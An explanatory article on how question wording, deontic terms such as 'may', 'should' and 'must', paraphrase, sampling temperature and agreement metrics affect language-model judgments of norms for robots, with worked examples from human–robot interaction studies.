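# How prompt wording, persona and sampling change language-model judgments of robot norms

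## How a language model is asked for a robot norm, and how agreement is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Roboticists use them to plan what a robot does. Since robots often work around people, some roboticists also ask the models social questions, such as whether a robot may drive between two people who are talking, or whether it should apologise after it drops a box. A norm verdict is an answer that classes an action as required, recommended, permitted or forbidden for a robot in a given situation.

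To evaluate a model's judgments of robot norms, researchers ask people the same questions and usually summarize the agreement in one number. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) did this for three earlier studies with human participants. The ratings from GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, correlated with people's at 0.82 in one study and 0.83 in another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked every item in the same order.

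A figure like that depends on both the model and how the question is asked. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), which describes software for rerunning human studies on language models, lists four things besides the model that affect the simulated answers: the persona (the role that the prompt assigns to the model), the phrasing, the order of the options and the response format.

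### What counts as a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates a norm, such as queuing for coffee, from a habit, such as putting milk in it, which many people do without insisting that others do the same.

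When the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Hardly any norms are therefore general enough to answer a question about what robots should do when no situation is specified.

A norm can prescribe an action, prohibit it, or permit it without requiring it. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) expresses these three kinds as "should", "must not" and "may". These words, and others such as "required" and "forbidden", are called deontic terms, and they also differ in strength. Malle and colleagues write a norm as an operator on an action and a context, $\mathbb{D}(A, C)$, whose value ranges from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed).

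Questionnaires very often ask how far people agree that a robot should do something, but a robot builder can't tell from a low rating whether the action is forbidden or merely unnecessary. If the question is whether the robot should apologise, someone who thinks an apology is optional and someone who thinks it would be quite wrong will both disagree. Both may tick "completely disagree", even though their views sit at 0.5 and 0 on the deontic scale.

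Robots also fit the definition a little awkwardly. Few communities have lived with robots long enough to have settled practices about them, so a norm for robots is probably based more on what people demand, or expect they would demand, than on what robots already do.

### The parts of one query

In one situation from the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a robot tries to grasp a box, fails, and throws it off the table. The prompt contains a description of this situation, a question about what the robot should do next, and a request to rate the statement "The robot should say what it is going to do next." Six parts of the query affect the model's rating.

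| Part | In this experiment | What a researcher can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The failed grasp, in one sentence | Wording, amount of detail, text or video, robot or person as the actor |
| Norm question | Whether the robot should announce its next action | The deontic term, the action, a positive or negative statement |
| Answer scale | 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) | Number, labels and order of the options; free text in place of a rating |
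| System prompt | "You are a participant in a research experiment." | The persona, or no persona at all |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, one answer per item | Temperature, number of runs, reasoning before the answer |
| Model name | gpt-4-0613 | The model, and the version of it |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. A run is one independent call to the model with the same prompt and settings. The digits at the end of the model name mark a snapshot, a dated version that the provider means to keep fixed. A name without these digits, such as "gpt-4", can be an alias, which the provider may point to a newer version. A prompt form is one combination of wording, layout, option order and answer format for a question whose content stays the same.

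A researcher can in principle vary all six parts, but comparing the model with people restricts some of them. If the participants and the model get different questions, a gap between their answers could come from the questions or from a difference in judgment. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore kept their prompts as close as they could to the original questionnaires, and they state that they never tuned a prompt to bring the answers nearer to the human ones. Two of the human studies came from papers that print the behaviours but not the exact questions, so the team wrote its own wording for those. They also added "Only provide the score", because some models otherwise occasionally replied that they could not answer.

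Each prompt contained one item and asked for one number, because the models often repeated a single score when they received all the items at once. People filling in a questionnaire see many items and can rate one against another. The paper lists this difference among its limitations.

Wachowiak and colleagues note that OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programs query its models, gave only limited access to the probabilities behind an answer, and that identical calls could return slightly different results even at settings that should prevent this. They checked that this variation was minimal and did not change their overall results.

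### From token probabilities to a verdict

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the digit "4" is typically one token. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how far the output departs from the most probable token. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats for the next token.

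Suppose that, for the dropped box, the model at $T = 1$ gives the token "4" a probability of 0.55, "5" a probability of 0.35 and "3" a probability of 0.10. It will then answer 4 a little more than half the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "4" to about 0.70, and a temperature of 2 reduces it to about 0.45. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, in this case "4".

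A single sampled answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a greedy answer is the most probable value in it. The greedy answer doesn't show how close the alternatives were, so a 4 looks the same whether the probabilities of 4 and 5 are 0.55 and 0.35 or 0.99 and 0.01. A small change in the probabilities can also change the greedy answer. If a rewording moves 0.11 of probability from 4 to 5 in the first case, the average rating rises only from 4.25 to 4.36, but the greedy answer switches from 4 to 5. On a yes/no question, the same shift would reverse a narrow verdict.

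Wachowiak and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout so that others could reproduce their results, but they also list alternatives. One is to average the valid ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This leaves out replies in which the model writes a sentence instead of the requested digit. Another is to raise the temperature and sample several answers. In an earlier study of a different topic, Wachowiak and one of the same colleagues found that averaging over probabilities changed the final results only slightly. That gives some reassurance about the correlations, but little about any single verdict. How much answers vary between runs depends on the model and the settings.

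If the model writes out reasons before its rating, the distribution gets another layer. Each possible chain of reasons $r$ leads to its own probabilities for the verdict $v$, and the overall probability is a sum over all of them:

$$P(v) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(v \mid r)$$

Nobody can read that sum off a single call. Estimating it takes repeated runs.

### Three ways to score agreement

Studies usually compare participants' average rating of each situation with a single rating from the model. They commonly use three kinds of measure to score the agreement.

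Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. Sort the situations by human rating, sort them again by model rating, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of situation $i$. With $n$ situations and no ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for the same order. It ignores how high or low the ratings are.

Mean error is the average of the model's rating minus the human rating, so it shows whether the model rates too high or too low overall. It doesn't measure whether the model ranks the situations in the same order as people do. Because positive and negative errors cancel, many researchers drop the signs before averaging, which gives the mean absolute error.

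Percentage agreement is the share of situations in which the two verdicts match. It does not correct for agreement expected by chance, and it counts small and large disagreements the same.

The three measures can disagree about which of two models is better. For example, people's average ratings for five situations, on a scale from 1 to 5, might be 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.2. Model A returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and model B returns 2 every time. A rating of 3 or more counts as "the robot should".

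| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | undefined |
| Mean error | +0.68 | −0.32 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Percentage agreement | 60% | 80% |

Model B's answers don't depend on the situation, yet it wins on three rows out of four. (This can happen with real models. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the oldest type of model, a GPT-3 version not trained to follow instructions, returned the same score for every item on robot communication, so they could not compute a correlation for it.) Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage agreement for chance. It equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two independent raters with the same answer frequencies would reach. Model B gets 0 and model A gets 0.29.

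The opposite problem also occurs in real data, where predictions can correlate well with human ratings and still be inaccurate. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores across all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models often gave the same score to situations that people rated differently.

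Agreement scores can be no more reliable than the human answers they are measured against, and people disagree even about everyday norms. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) had 210 people read short scenes in which someone gives a robot an ambiguous order, such as "hand me the spatula" when there are clean and dirty spatulas nearby. A norm, in this case cooking with clean tools, settles which object the speaker means. The researchers kept only the 51 scenes in which the object that fitted the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, the share of responses that picked only that object ranged from 31.1% to 64.7%, depending on the norm. A model that always chose the most popular object would therefore score 100% against "the human answer" while disagreeing with many participants.

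The highest of those shares, 64.7%, is for the norm against cleaning things that someone is using. Another 23.5% of responses picked the right object along with others, so about 88% included it. Yet the chance-corrected agreement between participants, measured with Fleiss' kappa (which handles many raters), was slightly negative, at −0.11. Kappa can be low despite this overlap because two people who each include an object 88% of the time, independently of each other, will agree in about 79% of cases by chance. The kappa value rests on only 17 responses, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

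### What the three reruns found

The human studies that Wachowiak and colleagues reran had 186, 126 and 239 participants. In the first, by much the same research group, participants watched 16 videos of a robot doing things such as making an error, failing to fulfil a request or breaking a social norm. They rated six ways for the robot to continue: apologise, explain why it did that, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. The models received a written description of each video.

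The other two studies are by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle. Participants read short descriptions of behaviour, for instance a robot nurse bringing an ill boy a big present, and rated how desirable, intentional and surprising it was. Of these ratings, only desirability comes close to a norm judgment. One paper covers behaviours that people judge alike whether a robot or a human performs them. The other covers behaviours that people judge differently depending on the actor. For these, the team subtracted the ratings for the human from those for the robot, or the reverse, and correlated the differences.

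| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2 70B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the robot should communicate | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| How people judge its behaviour | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Each entry is an average of separate rank correlations. GPT-4's correlations in the first study range from 0.66 for carrying on without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. The smaller LLaMA-2 model gave no answer to eight of the behaviour questions, so the team used that model's median rating for those answers.

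Had GPT-4 perhaps seen the human results in training? For the first study it could not have, since the data were still unpublished. For the paper that prints behaviours and ratings side by side, the team rewrote the descriptions in different words and got an average correlation of 0.81, close enough to 0.83 to make memorisation an unlikely explanation. (An average can of course stay put while individual ratings move about.)

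GPT-4 rated two of the communicative acts, saying what is happening and saying what comes next, 1.8 points higher than people did on average, on a scale whose ends are four points apart, although the rank correlations for these acts were 0.89 and 0.78. A robot that spoke whenever GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 or more would therefore speak in many situations that people had rated between 1 and 3. GPT-4 also rated robot behaviour about 1.3 points more desirable than people did, mostly where people were ambivalent.

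On the differences between ratings of robot and human actors, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness. Wachowiak and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to return the same score whoever acted. Differences between two ratings are noisier than the ratings themselves, so we should expect lower correlations here, but 0.03 is very low. The 0.83 correlation doesn't show that the model was judging robots specifically, because a model that ignored the word "robot" could still do well on behaviours that people judge alike for both actors.

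When the team added "Let's think step-by-step" to GPT-4's prompts, the average correlation fell by 0.15 in the communication study, by 0.12 for the behaviour ratings and by 0.24 for the robot–human differences. GPT-4 did not always give its reasons first, so the team rewrote the system prompt for the communication study to require this, and the correlation still fell by 0.15. For comparison, the correlations for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the behaviour ratings differ by 0.17. The team suggests that such ratings depend more on intuition and preference than on logic, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

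These results are all for models from 2023, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the same three studies on current models. Later related work measures other things. *InterSocialBench* (2026) compares human and model preferences for what a companion robot does at home, combining a preferred action with positive and negative judgments of the same candidate actions. It describes the 2024 result as alignment that depends on the task. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on everyday interactions between robots and residents of a home. The leading models score close together and well ahead of GPT-4o, but the scores measure whether the robot handled the task, not whether a rating matched a human average. Current models probably do better than GPT-4 on the original questions, but it is not known whether they still give ratings that are too high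 and still overlook who is acting.

### Carrying evidence over to robots

Much of the evidence on how prompts shift moral answers comes from human moral dilemmas, where the model judges what a person did or ought to do, rather than from questions about robots. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, describe the existing evaluations as focused mainly on matching human judgments in carefully curated scenarios. Prompts change answers by shifting probability between answer tokens, whatever the scenario is about, so it is reasonable to expect the same types of effect with robots, though not necessarily of the same size.

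People judge some behaviours differently when a robot performs them, and GPT-4 largely failed to reproduce this difference, so a finding about verdicts on people may not hold for verdicts on robots, even with every other word unchanged. Findings from dilemmas, which set serious harms against each other, may also not hold for the small norms a household robot mostly needs, such as which mug to fetch or whether to interrupt. Abrams and colleagues found models inconsistent on such small physical norms, even between nearly identical scenes. Their human participants gave divided answers, which lends little support to the idea that everyday cases are clearer than dilemmas and therefore less sensitive to wording.

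A robot also has to work out what situation it is in before it can apply a norm. When Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the written descriptions with video frames and dialogue transcripts, a version of GPT-4 with vision described only half of the videos correctly, and the average correlation in the communication study dropped from 0.82 to 0.57. One situation it misread was a robot driving so close to people that they had to step aside. Experiments on written dilemmas don't test for this kind of error, because the experimenter has already put the relevant facts into words.

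## Choosing between "may", "should" and "must"

The norm question is the part of a query where changing one word can produce a different question. Suppose a hospital robot finds a visitor in a room reserved for staff. A researcher could ask a language model to answer yes or no to each of these statements:

- The robot may tell the visitor to leave.
- The robot should tell the visitor to leave.
- The robot must tell the visitor to leave.
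- The robot must not tell the visitor to leave.

A sensible person could agree that the robot "may" tell the visitor to leave but deny that it "should" or "must", for instance because a nurse would handle the matter more tactfully. A model that answers this way isn't being inconsistent. But "The robot is required to tell the visitor to leave" means the same as the "must" statement, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other has reacted to the wording alone. Paraphrases that keep the verb can also shift answers, even though the question stays the same.

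### The coherence test

The four statements ask different things, but the answers constrain one another. Take all the ways the robot could behave in that room and call the acceptable ones $K$. Some of these are better than others; call the best ones $B$, and assume there is at least one. Let $A$ be the action of telling the visitor to leave. Then:

- "must $A$" means that every course of action in $K$ includes $A$;
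- "should $A$" means that every course of action in $B$ includes $A$;
- "may $A$" means that at least one course of action in $K$ includes $A$;
- "must not $A$" means that none in $K$ does.

Since $B$ is part of $K$, whatever holds throughout $K$ also holds throughout $B$, so "must" implies "should". Since $B$ isn't empty, "should" implies that some acceptable course includes $A$, which is what "may" means. And "must not" is simply the denial of "may":

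$$\text{must } A \Rightarrow \text{should } A \Rightarrow \text{may } A, \qquad \text{must not } A \Leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{may } A$$

Four yes/no answers can combine in sixteen ways. Only four of these are coherent, and each corresponds to one norm verdict.

| may | should | must | must not | Norm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | required |
| yes | yes | no | no | recommended |
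| yes | no | no | no | permitted |
| no | no | no | yes | forbidden |

"May yes, should no" is therefore consistent. "Should yes, may no" is not, because it recommends something that the robot isn't allowed to do.

A researcher can run this test without human data. Passing it doesn't show that the model's judgments match people's, since a model that labeled every action forbidden would pass every time. The test also works only if all four answers apply the same standard. If hospital policy bars robots from addressing visitors, and a visitor is about to touch something infectious, a person might well say that the robot should speak up, because that is best, and also that it may not, because policy forbids it. Naming the standard in the question ("according to the hospital's rules") removes the conflict.

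Negation can also make these words ambiguous. "The robot may not tell the visitor to leave" normally prohibits the action, but it can also mean that the robot is free to stay silent, or that it possibly won't speak. "Is not allowed to" and "is allowed not to" each have only one of these meanings. A "no" to the "should" statement, like a low rating for the robot's apology, can mean either "unnecessary" or "better not". Both fit the "permitted" row, but adding a fifth statement with "should not" would distinguish them.

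### Do models follow these inferences?

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this scheme on five models from 2024. In each problem, the model had to decide whether a hypothesis followed from a premise. The few-shot prompts added one solved example of each inference pattern. Here are GPT-4o's results on four patterns, with 60 problems in each.

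| Inference | Correct answer | No examples | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | follows | 57% | 82% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | follows | 100% | 100% |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | follows | 72% | 90% |
| Permitted, so obligatory | does not follow | 100% | 100% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would accept both, but GPT-4o accepted one every time and the other only slightly more than half the time.

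Ozeki and colleagues trace many of these errors to how the problems express permission. Given "You must take care of your health", GPT-4o refused to conclude "You can choose to take care of your health" because a choice implies an option to refuse, which is a fair reading of the English. "Can choose to" is one of five phrases for permission in the benchmark, so if the phrases are equally common, it appears in about 20% of the problems. GPT-4o got 43% wrong without examples and 18% wrong with them. The phrase could therefore account for nearly all the errors with examples, but not all the errors without them.

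"May" carries a weaker version of the same hint, because someone told "you may leave" usually infers that they don't have to. A model that answers yes to "must" and no to "may" about the hospital robot may be responding to this hint rather than judging the case inconsistently. Asking whether it is "acceptable" for the robot to tell the visitor to leave should reduce the problem, although the benchmark doesn't report accuracy for each phrase.

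Questions that join two actions with "or" are best avoided. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation and permission, allows the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". Most people find this step absurd, and the benchmark counts it as an error. GPT-4o accepted such steps in 60% of cases when the prompt contained no examples. "The robot must tell the visitor to leave or call a nurse" has the same form, and two readers could disagree about what answering "yes" commits them to.

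The benchmark contains no problems that use "should", because standard deontic logic has no separate operator for it. It remains to be tested whether models respect the steps from "must" to "should" and from "should" to "may".

### The strength of deontic terms for people

The coherence test sorts actions into four classes, but people make finer distinctions. Malle measured these in four studies with English speakers. In the last one, 190 participants imagined joining a new community where someone was teaching them its norms. They read each term in a sentence such as "Doing this is essential" and rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly the community wants members to do the action or tries to deter them from it. They also ranked the terms. Malle kept the terms whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task, which left five strengths of prescription and five of prohibition.

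| Prescription | Mean | Prohibition | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

Three terms for permission lie between the two sides. Participants in an earlier study rated them from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Permitted" scored 0.41, a little above neutral, while "discretionary" scored −0.05 and "tolerated" −0.25.

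People agreed fairly well. The average correlation between one participant's answers and the group's ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the task and the side of the scale. In the first of the four studies, people agreed on the terms about as much as they agreed on whether morally significant behaviours are good or bad.

The scale can help us judge roughly whether replacing a word changes the question or only its wording. Replacing "expected" with "suggested" moves the mean by 3.5 points, which is enough to change the question. In Malle's second study, "unacceptable" and "disallowed" had almost the same strength, so swapping them should leave the question unchanged. The distances aren't completely stable, though. "Called for" and "expected" were also indistinguishable in the second study but were 1.6 points apart in the last one. Malle leaves open whether equal distances on the scale represent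 equal differences in strength.

All these terms had to fit the phrase "doing this is ...", so they are adjectives or participles, and "should", "must" and "may" are missing. "Must" presumably belongs near "required", and "should" somewhere between "suggested" and "expected", which is a wide range. Two participants who agree that the robot "should" speak to the visitor could use the word with quite different strengths, and so could a participant and a model.

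### Obligation words inside the text

A deontic term can also appear in the text the model has to judge. The hospital description might mention that visitors "must" wear a badge, and many questionnaires ask people to rate a statement that itself contains "should".

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, measured how much adding a word like "must" changes a model's answer. They took about 440 everyday sentences that express no duty, such as one about a parent putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake, and made versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" inserted. The models had to label each sentence 1 if it was deontic and 0 if not, considering its context and meaning.

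GPT-4o labelled 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic when they had no obligation word and 98% when they had one. Across the six models in the main comparison, adding an obligation word raised the share from at most 4% to between 54% and 98%. "Must" had the largest effect, averaging 86% over the models, and "have to" had the smallest, at 64%.

A second set of sentences described people doing what their role demands, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o labelled 6% of these as deontic without an obligation word and 99% with one. Its answer therefore depended on the obligation word, almost regardless of whether the sentence described a duty.

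People also respond to the word "must". Park and colleagues asked 100 participants whether the context of a sentence implied an obligation, using pairs of sentences with and without it. They reported the average answers on a scale from 0 to 5.

| | People, without | People, with | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Sentences about duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

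Two flaws in the comparison probably exaggerate how much more the word shifts GPT-4o's scores than the participants'. First, the paper's appendix describes the participants' scale as running from 1 to 5, so their scores could not have been as low as GPT-4o's lowest. Second, GPT-4o's four scores are exactly five times the shares of sentences it labelled as deontic (0.02, 0.98, 0.06 and 0.99), so they are probably yes/no labels converted to the larger scale. The participants could choose values in between. If they had also been limited to yes or no, an average of 3.33 might have turned into mostly yes. The table does show that the word shifts both sets of scores in the same direction.

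GPT-4o may not have made a mistake. "I must play with the boy's cars" is deontic in form, since it states an obligation whether or not one exists, and a prompt that asks whether a sentence "is deontic" can be read as a question about form. Park and colleagues tried two other wordings. When the prompt asked whether the sentence was an obligation, the effect persisted. When it asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, a wording they call strict, GPT-4o and two other models gave almost no positive labels to everyday sentences, with or without an obligation word. The remaining models still gave more positive labels when the word was present.

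The objection has some merit for GPT-4o, because its answers depended on what the prompt asked about and it did not treat every "must" as binding. The objection doesn't apply to the models whose answers still changed with the word under the strict wording. The strict wording is also too demanding, because hardly any norm for a hospital robot holds in all cases, so a model could reject them all and appear unbiased. A robot builder usually wants to know whether an ordinary obligation, one with exceptions, applies in the current situation.

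Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that. It uses 110 short scenarios in which someone has an obligation and then can't easily meet it, like a food bank volunteer who has a family emergency on the day. The models judged whether the person was still bound to comply. Adding obligation words made little difference, and not in a consistent direction. Word choice may matter less when the prompt describes a concrete conflict. If so, robot queries that describe the situation fully would be less sensitive to it.

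### Examples as a remedy

Park and colleagues reduced the effect by adding two positive and two negative examples, labelled by meaning, to the prompt. They also told the model to explain its reasoning. "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" counts as an obligation, while "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" does not. With this prompt, GPT-4o labelled 8% of the everyday sentences containing obligation words as deontic, down from 62%. The average over six models fell from 88% to 28% for these sentences and stayed at 95% for sentences about duties.

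The starting figure of 62% is far below the 98% that GPT-4o reached in the main experiment on the same kind of sentence. Some detail of the setup evidently has a large effect, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which brought the six-model average down to 41% before the request for reasoning was added. Adding that request did not improve GPT-4o's results. Asking for reasoning without examples did little for GPT-4o-mini, which still labelled at least 94% of the everyday sentences as deontic.

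Unbalanced examples can make a model's labels less accurate. Given a single positive example, one small Llama model labelled only 3% of the sentences about duties as deontic, compared with 100% when it had no examples. The example labels also reflect their author's opinions. One of the negative examples is "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party", but this is a norm in a community where people resent guests who arrive empty-handed.

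When a study compares a model with people, giving the model examples creates another difference between them, because the participants saw none. A researcher who uses examples should take them from outside the survey and report agreement with and without them.

### Norms in the model's own words

Some researchers have a model write the norms for a situation and then sort those norms by verb, counting the ones with "must" as required and the ones with "should" as recommended. This works only if models use these verbs roughly as people do.

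In the preprint *The Deontic Gap* (2026), Hart, Allred and colleagues counted obligation verbs in human and machine text. When people gave personal advice or judged other people's conduct, they used "must", "should", "have to", "need to" and similar forms about 50 times per 10,000 words. Eleven models answering the same requests used them between 13 and 34 times. In stories written from the same 150 prompts, the rates were 25.7 for people, 7.6 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A coder who identified norms by these verbs would find fewer in the models' text even if the models and the people made the same judgments.

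The mix of verbs differs too. These are the rates per 10,000 words, averaged over a set of news-based narratives and a set of answers to questions:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

"Must" makes up 29% of the combined uses of "should" and "must" in human writing, and a little over 40% in the models' writing. The coding scheme would therefore make the models look stricter than people, but they may only be writing more formally, which is roughly how Hart and colleagues explain the difference. The pattern changes with the type of text. In student essays, GPT-4o rarely used "need to", while people used it often. In the stories, both models used "must" less than people did.

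Counting words can't separate an obligation from a guess. The paper's examples of obligation language include "must be a witch", where "must" expresses a guess. Also, none of the texts are lists of norms for robots. Still, the differences are large enough that a model's choice of verb shouldn't be used to judge norm strength. It is safer to let the model write the norm and then ask it, in a separate call, to choose a term from Malle's scale, with human coders choosing terms for norms that people wrote.

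### What is right and what people do

A question can also drop the deontic term and ask what people actually do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime, and they vary how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the culprit, from stranger to family member. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" With 432 prompts per question and three runs of each, six models gave these average results:

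| Question | Share of "report" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right? | above 0.9 |
| Do you? | above 0.9 |
| Do people? | about 0.5 |

The models' predictions of what people would do depended strongly on the relationship, and the models often explained a "no" by citing loyalty to a friend or relative. Their judgments of what is right barely changed with the relationship. Their statements about their own conduct followed these judgments rather than their predictions about people.

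The same split could easily arise in the hospital. Staff may often be too busy or too polite to send a visitor out, so the model could answer "no" to "Do people tell visitors to leave?" even though the robot should speak up. A researcher who used that question to measure the norm would conclude that the model is lenient.

The study also combines "may" and "should" in one question. It explains "Is it right to report it?" as asking both whether reporting is morally acceptable and what the witness should do, so some of the yes answers may mean only that reporting is allowed. To check the models' predictions of human behaviour, the researchers had four annotators decide whether each of 80 cases should be reported. The annotators' answers correlated above 0.90 with the predictions, but this is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because the annotators judged what people should do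 rather than what they actually do.

A prompt can also ask the model to predict what people would *say* the robot should do. In Matthew Grizzard's experiment, for example, OpenAI models predicted participants' moral ratings. This wording suits studies meant to forecast survey results, but it doesn't show what verdict the model would give if a robot asked it directly.

### Matching the verb to the survey

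Researchers comparing a model's judgments with people's should give the model the same deontic term the survey used ("may", "should" or "must"), in the same kind of question and on the same scale, and draw only conclusions that the term supports.

| The survey asked people | Ask the model | What a low or negative answer means |
|---|---|---|
| how far they agree that the robot should do it | the same "should" statement | not recommended, and possibly forbidden |
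| whether the robot may do it, or whether it is acceptable | the same term | forbidden |
| whether the robot must do it, or is required to | the same term | not required, and possibly still recommended |
| what people or robots usually do | the same prediction | nothing about the norm |

If the survey's exact wording is lost, as it was for two of the three studies that Wachowiak and colleagues reran, the researcher can try each plausible verb and report how closely the model's answers match the human answers for each one. Choosing the verb with the closest match would amount to tuning the prompt on the human answers.

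A robot builder who needs a norm verdict and has no survey to match can put the "may", "should", "must" and "must not" statements to the model in four separate calls. Yes/no questions have their own biases, so coherent answers don't prove the verdict is sound. But if the answers fit none of the four coherent rows, the robot has no usable verdict and should leave the visitor to staff.

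## Rewording the situation without changing its meaning

After choosing the verb, a researcher still has to describe the situation, and the same facts can be described in many ways. If the facts stay the same, the norm verdict should too. To test this, a researcher can give a model several paraphrases of one vignette (a short written scene) and count how often the verdict changes, or flips. A flip is evidence of instability only if the new wording didn't change what happened in the scene.

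### Writing and checking a paraphrase

Suppose the question is whether a robot may drive between two people in this vignette:

> A delivery robot is carrying blood samples along a hospital corridor to the laboratory for a nurse. Two visitors are standing in the corridor, talking. If the robot drives between them, it will arrive a minute sooner.

Before rewording anything, the researcher should list the facts that a norm could depend on.

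| Fact | In the vignette |
|---|---|
| Who acts | A delivery robot |
| Where | A hospital corridor |
| For whom | A nurse |
| Who else is affected | Two visitors in conversation |
| With what result | The samples arrive a minute sooner |
| What the text leaves open | Whether the samples are urgent, and whether the robot could go round |

The last row is easy to forget, and a paraphrase can easily fill one of those gaps by accident. This version keeps every row as it was:

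> Two visitors are standing and talking in a hospital corridor. A delivery robot is taking blood samples down the corridor to the laboratory for a nurse, and it will get there a minute sooner if it drives between them.

This one doesn't:

> A delivery robot is rushing blood samples to the laboratory for a nurse, but two visitors are blocking the hospital corridor with their conversation. If the robot drives between them, it will arrive a minute sooner.

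"Rushing" suggests that the samples are urgent. "Blocking" suggests that the robot can't go around the visitors and that they are at fault. If a model's answer changes from no for the original to yes for this version, both answers may be correct.

Four rules help to keep such changes out:

1. Change one kind of thing at a time, such as sentence order or synonyms, and leave the norm question, the answer options and the system prompt untouched.
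2. Give each version to readers who haven't seen the others and have them fill in the table of facts, with "the text doesn't say" as a possible answer. Reject any version that produces a different table.
3. Show readers the original and the paraphrase side by side, and ask whether any difference between them could justify a different verdict.
4. Settle the set of paraphrases before querying the model. Dropping one afterwards because it flipped the verdict would hide the very effect under study.

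Asking reviewers a general question about whether anything else changed is a weak check. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 machine-written variants of everyday moral stories. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, but they agreed on this question for only 75% of the variants, which implies that both noticed changes in just one of the same variants. Answers to questions about particular facts should depend less on what each reviewer happens to notice.

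Some rewrites also failed to follow the instructions. The rewriting model was told to remove a sentence that didn't matter, but in a story about body image it removed the narrator's height, age and weight, which were relevant to the story. At least three of the four models tested then changed their verdict.

### Robot scenes in three formats

Abrams and colleagues gave people ambiguous orders, such as a request for "the spatula" when some spatulas are dirty. These orders belong to a test set called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), which started with 120 handwritten scenes covering seven norms and two conflicts between norms. Each participant read six scenes, and each scene got about ten answers. Abrams and colleagues kept 51 of the scenes and used a program to generate 9,000 new ones from them, changing the objects and settings but keeping properties such as "clean" and "dirty".

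No one tested the generated scenes on people. Abrams and colleagues argue that the right answers carry over from the human study, since the program varies only inessential details, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. In the human study, a person asks a robot for a spatula. In the generated scene, Jordan asks Taylor for a mug, and an accompanying formal description lists both as human. Replacing the robot with a human probably makes no difference to the choice between a clean and a dirty mug, but it would matter for a norm that people apply differently to robots.

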